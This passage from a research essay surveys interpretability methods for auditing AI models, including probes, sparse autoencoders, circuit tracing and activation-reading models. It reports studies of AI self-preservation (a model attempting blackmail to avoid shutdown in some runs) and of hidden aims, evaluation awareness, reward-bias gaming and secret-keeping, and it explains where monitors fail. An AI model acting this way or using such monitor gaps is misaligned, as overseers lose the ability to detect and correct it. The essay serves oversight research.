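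*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a commercial system. Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language-model monitors were Flash itself, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash Lite, each prompted to classify the request. The last column below is a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

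| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised by an AI | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

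The plain probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short malicious request has little effect on the score in a prompt of nearly a million tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It ranks between Flash Lite and Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. According to the paper's text, another variant outperformed all the language models, but in the paper's results that variant has an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so near-parity is a fair reading.

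Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, which gave a lower error than either alone. McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes and monitors make different mistakes. An inspector therefore has a reason to use a probe even if it could read the text reasonably well without one.

Both experiments relied on capable labellers. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, wrote and labelled the conversations on which McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes, and cybersecurity experts labelled the attack requests for Gemini. The probes let the researchers reuse the labellers' judgment with little compute. A good enough reader could also detect both of the properties the probes were trained on from the text. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from the activations, which is the case where an outmatched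 auditor most needs access.

### Deception and evaluation awareness

Deception may be one such state. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and others as evidence that probes can detect it reliably across varied datasets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports mixed results for probes trained on lies that a model had been told to tell. When researchers tested them on models fine-tuned to deceive without instruction, the probes worked on one model but failed on another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

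*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split for Llama-3.3-70B. Each honesty probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood it was trained on, but the paper's own probes and those from earlier work all failed to detect sycophantic lying. Probes transferred better in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Assistant training seems to separate sycophantic lying from other kinds of falsehood in the activations, so a developer could unintentionally weaken an auditor's probe.

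A high AUROC also makes a probe look better than it is, because an auditor has to pick a threshold. If the scores of honest and deceptive texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the deceptive texts when it raises false alarms on 1% of the honest ones.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to study because nobody knows whether the model has recognized a test on a given prompt. Developers usually look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but these can become rarer even as recognition becomes more common. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. The detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

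Those figures come from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to leave the subject of testing out of its reasoning but put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, so that they would know when it did. They then used ten linear probes built on the original model to try to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared.

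The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. It did well on two of them (0.794 and 0.850) but was indistinguishable from guessing on the other two. Probes trained on the contrast between prompts that announce a real user and prompts that announce a test had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Methods that turn activations into text were also unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but if probe scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.661 would catch about 4% of the cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

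The label may explain part of this failure. The model produced the sign on nearly all multiple-choice knowledge questions but on only 5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model remarked on being tested in response to 14% of them. The sign apparently tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question better than it tracks suspicion about someone's intentions. A probe that correctly detected suspicion would therefore score badly against this label.

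### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Even a much better probe runs into trouble when the behaviour is rare. Let r be the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour, d the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(real | alarm) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

If a probe catches 99% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate, and the behaviour occurs in one transcript out of 10,000, only about 1% of the probe's alarms will be real. Among a million transcripts, it flags 99 of the 100 that contain the behaviour and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. To make half of the alarms real, the auditor would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000. With the 43% detection rate that McKenzie and colleagues measured, and the same 1% false alarm rate, about 0.4% of the alarms would be real.

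The auditor also could not detect the behaviour by counting alarms. A model without the behaviour would produce about 10,000 alarms in a million transcripts, give or take 100 by chance, and the model with the behaviour produces only 98 more.

The probe has still reduced the number of transcripts to check from a million to about ten thousand while missing only one real case. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones, which someone would then have to read. This is easy if the behaviour is obvious once found, such as the target writing out a plan to copy its own weights. If the behaviour is a subtle flaw in a program, the reader will need the judgement that the auditor lacked at the start.

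### What the auditor has to supply

An auditor has to specify a property before training a probe to detect it. McKenzie and colleagues count this among the main practical difficulties, since every concept needs its own training data. The property also needs a clear definition. Probes for "high-stakes" situations did worse on datasets where people disagreed more about what counts as high-stakes.

The auditor also needs labels that it can trust. An inspector serving two rival states can't take them from the developer under inspection, but experts from both sides could prepare them in advance. A modest number may help considerably. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probes of McKenzie and colleagues. The inspector can reuse the labelled text for the next target, but it generally has to fit a new probe direction w, because separately trained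 models arrange their activations differently.

Finally, the auditor must check that the probe tracks the property itself and not something that merely accompanies it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements, and applies this test to truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the wording-only classifier scored 49%. This is good evidence that the probes picked up more than the wording. But when the training statements were all of the "larger" form and the test statements all of the "smaller" form, accuracy was 7% on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The probe for the smaller model had mostly learned something that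 reverses when the wording does. Poulis and colleagues saw the same reversal with the word "not", in early layers where the probe had been almost perfect on plain statements.

Accidental clues can be as crude as a prompt's first word. In one benchmark that Donnelly and colleagues used, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could have scored very well on that benchmark without learning anything about evaluation.

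An auditor with white-box access can also push the activations along w and see whether the target's behaviour changes as it should. This test is useful, but a probe can pass it and still be a poor detector. When Donnelly and colleagues pushed their model along one of their evaluation directions at several layers, the share of HarmBench answers containing the section sign rose from 5% to 41%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Used as a probe, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

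All of these checks require cases where the auditor knows the answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that where the auditor doesn't, a probe may stop working without any sign until the failure is catastrophic.

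## Breaking a model into features and circuits, and how this scales

A probe detects only a property that somebody has named. An auditor without a specific suspicion therefore needs an inventory of what the model represents, so that it can look for items that don't belong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to produce such an inventory. Circuit tracing uses a similar inventory to work out how a model arrived at a particular answer.

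### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can rarely interpret a single number in an activation, because each number responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many numbers, with different concepts sharing the same numbers. If only a few concepts are present at once, researchers should be able to separate them.

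Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-4. For an activation x, it computes:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

1. The encoder, W_enc, gives x a score for each of n features, where n is far larger than the number of entries in x. The vector b is a learned offset.
2. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This is the sparsity in the name.
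3. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies the directions of the k surviving features by their scores and adds them up. For a French sentence about a bridge, the sum might contain 4 times a "French" direction and 3 times a "bridges" direction, plus some smaller terms.
4. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy.

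Earlier SAEs added a penalty, λ Σ|z_i|, to the loss instead of using a TopK step. The penalty also keeps most scores at zero, but it shrinks the others as a side effect.

Each row of W_enc works much like the direction w of a linear probe, so an SAE resembles millions of probes trained without labelled texts. The auditor doesn't have to choose a property in advance, but someone has to name the features after training.

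### Who can write the labels

To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Researchers often test the label by giving it to another model, which predicts from the label alone where the feature will be active in new text. The closer the predictions are to the feature's actual activations, the better the label.

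This test can reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, although it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. They add that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. An inspector could easily miss a feature for loyalty to one politician if the labeller describes it as "politics".

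A weak auditor can do its own labelling only if label quality depends little on the labeller's ability. The most direct evidence is from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had language models of different strengths label single neurons in GPT-2. The labels' average score rose with the labeller's capability, but even GPT-4 scored lower than people. When Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in 2025, they also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

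A stronger labeller does seem to write better labels, but the OpenAI experiment doesn't show how much this would help an inspector less capable than the model it inspects, because GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2. If a feature tracked a subtle kind of software vulnerability, such an inspector wouldn't see what the passages that activate it have in common. It could still find out that its label was poor, because the label would predict the feature's activity on new text badly. It could then leave that feature to human experts, although a dictionary with millions of features might produce more of these than they could review.

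### Tracing a circuit

An inventory of features doesn't show what the model does with them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present Anthropic's method for finding out, one prompt at a time:

1. They train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the activation at each layer, but instead of rebuilding that activation it predicts the output of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A feature at one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones.
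2. For the chosen prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features and add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The altered model gives exactly the original output on this prompt, and the input to each feature is now a simple sum.
3. They calculate the influence of each feature s on each later feature t as A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where a_s is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The influences on t, including those from the prompt's tokens and from the leftover errors, add up to its input.
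4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so an algorithm removes the features and connections that hardly affect the output.
5. A researcher labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and then suppresses some groups in the original model, to check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it calculated 36 + 59. The graph contained two main kinds of path. One kind used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The other estimated the size of the sum, with features for values around 92. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should by the same logic have given 92, but the model answered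 91. The graph therefore correctly showed how the calculation was split between the two kinds of path, but some of its details were wrong.

A graph like this explains one answer to one prompt. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty must already have a prompt where the loyalty affects the answer, so circuit tracing is better at explaining a suspicious output than at finding one.

### Four ways to measure scaling

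Training a dictionary takes a great deal of compute but no insight into the target model, so it should suit a weak auditor with wealthy backers. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features, covered a single layer and took 40 billion tokens to train. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same year, had 34 million features, of which 22 million were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to anything. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7%, but compute still rises steeply with dictionary size. For a dictionary of n features, the number of tokens needed for full training grows roughly as n^0.65, and the arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to n. A dictionary ten times larger therefore takes about 10^1.65, or 45, times as much compute.

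The larger dictionary would leave only slightly less of the model unexplained. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and for k = 32 it works out as:

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

A dictionary that always guessed the average activation would have an error of 1. The formula gives an error of 0.30 with 16 million features and 0.27 with 160 million. The predicted error never falls below 0.20, however many features the dictionary has, perhaps because some of the activation is unstructured noise or has a structure that a list of features can't capture.

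When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the dictionary's imperfect copies, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. An inspector who received only the second figure would greatly overestimate how much they could see.

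The transcoders that Anthropic trained in 2025 also captured only part of the models' computation. The largest one for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's next token half the time on prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, although Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. Because the method freezes attention patterns, its graphs don't explain why the model drew on one earlier token and not another.

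A dictionary with low error can still lack the concept an auditor needs. Gao and colleagues tested for this with 61 sets of labelled texts, covering properties such as sentiment and language. They looked for the single feature that best predicted each property, and larger dictionaries generally did better. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts, and a planted loyalty might come up in training far less often than a London borough.

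Labour may be the tightest limit of the four. When Anthropic announced its circuit-tracing work in March 2025, it estimated that each prompt took a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. Features in the middle layers, which tend to be the most abstract, were harder to label than those near the input or output. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes in the graph. The default setting left 55 but lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the important computation the graph accounts for.

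Hours of work don't always produce an explanation. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's method, tracing yields a satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Haiku. Its nine case studies show what a graph can reveal when tracing works, but an inspector can't choose cases by whether tracing works on them.

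Reading a feature is quicker than tracing a circuit, but there are far more features to read. Haiku's transcoder had about 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token transcript would produce about 235,000 activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the same difficulty with SAEs and adds that many of the features are "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

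The proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole conversational turn and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The top features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

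The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. When asked to identify the right turn among ten from its features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, so averaging discards some detail. These results are preliminary and come from a model with seven billion parameters, and the judge was again more capable than the model whose features it was reading.

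### The dispute over prospects

In March 2025, the same month as Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising SAEs. The team had used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. If the features were the model's real building blocks, the classifiers using them should have generalised better than probes fitted to raw activations.

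Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made a broader argument two months later. He doubted that interpretability would ever reliably detect deception in a very capable model, because a tool that misses part of the computation can't rule out something bad in the part it misses. He had similar doubts about judging models by their behaviour, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

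The DeepMind result is strong evidence against using SAEs where a probe would do. Because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples of it, the result is weaker evidence about an auditor with no particular suspicion. Nanda's argument applies fully to that auditor. With an error floor of 0.20 and four in ten boroughs missing from the dictionary, an inspector can't certify that a model has no hidden loyalty just because the dictionary doesn't list one.

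Anthropic's researchers have mostly made the more modest claim that their tools generate hypotheses for other experiments to test. The two camps also work together. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, with an overview of the field that Nanda co-wrote. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" school, which judges tools by their performance on safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which aims at complete understanding. The pragmatic standard is more useful to an inspector, who needs a confirmable finding rather than a full account of the target model.

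By that standard, Anthropic's best new evidence is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It introduces the Jacobian lens, which needs neither a trained dictionary nor a labeller. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h_ℓ would change the final activation at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

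J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of that word in one context.

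When the model is given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so it was evidently using the concept the lens had shown.

The lens captures at most 10% of the variation in the activations, a low share compared with any SAE, but what it captures has an outsized role in reasoning. In 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the researchers split the model's representation of that step into the part that the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part for another concept's changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28%. The share of activation left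 unexplained is therefore a poor guide to how much an auditor is missing, because much of the remainder is routine processing.

One of the audits in the paper comes close to the inspector's problem. Researchers had trained a model to please the known biases of the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide this aim from users. Even on an unrelated question such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in the lens just before the model replied. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim. Reading such a list takes very little ability. But Gurnee and colleagues knew about the hidden aim when they chose which words to count, whereas an inspector would have to notice two odd words among "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and then guess what connected them.

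In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, it remarked that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. No auditor, however capable, would have found this by questioning the unaltered model.

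These findings weaken the case for pessimism about hypothesis-free tools, but they don't answer Nanda's objection. The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It can also miss behaviour that has become routine. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named the passage's language as French but kept writing in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. They don't claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient, and they see it as a complement to methods that describe activations in full sentences but require far more resources.

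### Whether larger models are harder to read

Several measurements suggest that larger models are harder to explain fully. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. Many GPT-4 features still responded to a mixture of things. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, neuron labels also became less accurate as the labelled model grew. Haiku's higher reconstruction error fits this pattern.

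The parts of a model that researchers can read may become clearer as models get larger. Ameisen and colleagues found richer abstractions in Haiku than in their 18-layer model, and chose Haiku for the addition example because its patterns were cleaner. Swapping one intermediate concept for another with the Jacobian lens redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on each of the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were also better at keeping a concept active when asked, so that it appeared in the lens while they copied an unrelated sentence.

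The evidence is thin in both directions. Most of the comparisons involve two or three models, and the developers ran them on their own systems. *J-Space*, a tutorial on Hugging Face's site, reproduces the lens on an open model, but only for a small example. The two transcoders differed in size and in the number of features active at once, so their errors aren't strictly comparable. Success at swapping concepts is also an indirect measure of readability, since a more capable model may reason more reliably from whatever concept it receives. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they found changes with model size. None of these studies kept the inspector fixed while the target grew more capable, so they can't show how quickly a fixed inspector would lose the ability to read newer models.

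## Models trained to describe activations in words

The Jacobian lens can show an inspector the words "reward" and "bias", but the inspector has to work out what connects them. Several groups now train language models to take an activation as input and write sentences about it. The inspector then has less to interpret, but has to decide how far to believe the sentences.

### Asking questions about an activation

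An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 for narrow tasks, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose versions. An oracle works like this:

1. The target model processes a text, and the auditor records its activations v_1 to v_K at one layer.
2. The oracle receives a separate prompt, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation.
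3. After the oracle's second layer, the auditor's code changes the oracle's own activation h_i at each question mark to h_i′ (formula below).
4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, so the formula rescales the target's activation to the length of the oracle's own activation and then adds it. The oracle never receives the text that the target was processing.

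Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target had hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions using activations from the conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded, and researchers can make any number of these examples from ordinary text. The training taught the oracles to put the content of activations into words, but none of the examples came from a model with a secret.

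The researchers then tested the oracles on models that did have secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks. That method was only a prompting trick that had the model complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

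Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. It needed so little computing because it left the original weights unchanged and adjusted only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

### Descriptions without a question

An auditor with no particular suspicion doesn't know what to ask an oracle. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, the oracle might answer yes only because that is plausible.

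A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target:

1. The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token, and it writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
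2. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only z and computes a rebuilt activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss L, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. The researchers measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

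FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

A plain copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when given one. So before the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

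In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h and receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each one. Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reconstruct h from the descriptions by ordinary gradient descent. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style keep them in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

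### What the descriptions showed about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, references to that language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

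The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. No one had thought to ask the model about this. But confirming the guess required the training data, so an inspector with only the weights would have been left with a plausible theory.

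In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An inspector would also have to judge what such descriptions mean.

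The team also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and flagged the transcript if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any description. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned testing in its written output.

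The method counts a transcript on the strength of one description, so small errors add up. If the NLA and the grader wrongly reported awareness for one activation in a thousand, they would flag about 5% of transcripts:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

The NLA can also miss obvious cases. In the test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness, because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates of detected awareness only for comparison. The rate rose when they steered the activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it. It also fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

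*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to all these changes in the same way, even if the model did not believe that anyone was testing it. The section-sign experiment by Donnelly and colleagues had a similar ambiguity, since the sign seemed to track whether a prompt looked like an exam question. The Claude results are good evidence that the model represents some difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence about what it believes.

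### A reader made from the target

In both recipes, the reader (the model that turns activations into words) is a copy of the target or of the model the target was fine-tuned from. This could be a great help to an inspector less capable than the target. If the target can recognise a technique for attacking software that the inspector has never met, a copy probably can too, and it may be able to describe the technique in plain English, so that the inspector only has to read the description.

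Some evidence suggests that a model is especially well placed to explain itself, which Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers fine-tuned various models to explain various target models. Each target explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones, and explainers did better the more they resembled the target. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the explanations a model gives in its ordinary answers helped to predict its behaviour better than explanations written by models from other families, including stronger ones. But Barez and colleagues also cite a study in which models could predict their own sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, no better than they could predict other models'.

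If the hypothesis is right, an inspector that is an older model from another developer would read the target's activations poorly, and even a more capable outside model might do worse than a copy of the target. The inspector would do better using a reader made from the target, but that has drawbacks.

Training and running an NLA takes substantial computing power. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, and frontier models are probably much larger. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Because an NLA contains the target's weights or something very close to them, an inspector with de facto white-box access would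 have to train and run it on the developer's machines.

NLAs may not need to be retrained for every version of a model. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs from an early snapshot of a model, and they seem to work on later versions, although the researchers didn't study this carefully. NLAs can also describe what fine-tuning changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used them to recover most of the secret words hidden in a set of fine-tuned models.

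Trusting the reader is a harder problem. The two states chose their inspector because they had years to examine it, but they have had no such chance with a new reader made from the model under suspicion. The reader's descriptions may also draw on knowledge in its own weights. Anthropic's team made an NLA from a model with a flaw planted through training documents about an invented Oxford study. The NLA's training text didn't contain those documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. This was useful, and an auditing agent with the NLA could trace the flaw without seeing the training data. But a reader that can draw on its own weights can also describe something that isn't in the activation.

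A copy may also share the target's limitations. A model with a backdoor may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other tools can detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues aren't sure that an NLA would do better. They speculate that a verbalizer might report honestly even when the target would lie, because its training rewards a complete description. This remains untested against a serious opponent, since the researchers had trained the target models in these experiments to keep secrets in conversation, not to corrupt verbalizers made from them.

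### A blind spot for the secret itself

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a target's own activations read that target less well than oracles trained on other models' activations, even though training on the target might be expected to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles that differed only in which model's activations they learned from. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word when the target would give hints and had been fine-tuned only on the word game.

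| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a target that hid both. A linear probe could still recover "leaf" from the oracle's activations, and removing the effect of training from some of the oracle's middle layers raised the probability it gave the word. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout the training examples and never helped to answer a question.

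This failure is a problem for an inspector because a loyalty built into the target could affect activations on every topic. To avoid it, the inspector could train the reader on an earlier version without the loyalty, but would have to know which version that was, and there may be none if the loyalty dates from the start of training. The failure isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's NLA did reveal the flaw of the model it came from. The effect was also much smaller for targets trained to refuse all questions about their secret, though every oracle did worse on those targets.

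### Smaller and unrelated readers

A reader could avoid some of these problems if it came from a model that the inspector's principals already trusted. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes the closest method so far, which uses one reader for several targets and an adapter that translates each target's activations into a form the reader can use. A reader based on Qwen3-4B described activations from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma-3-12B, a model three times its size from another developer. Overall, it scored competitively with readers made from the targets themselves.

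This encouraging result suggests that privileged access may be helpful rather than necessary. But the scores measure how closely a description's wording matches a reference text, and matching a reference text is much easier than finding a secret. When the target was fixed at Llama-3.1-8B and the reader varied, the largest reader, with 14 billion parameters, did best on every measure, so a weak reader is still at a disadvantage. A gap between 4 and 12 billion parameters also doesn't show how well an old inspector would handle a frontier model a generation ahead of it.

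*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require training a reader. It starts from an existing lens and has the target model, with its weights unchanged, complete candidate phrases. This saves most of the preparation for each new model, but the descriptions still come from the target's own computations, so the problem of trust remains.

### Invented details and misplaced confidence

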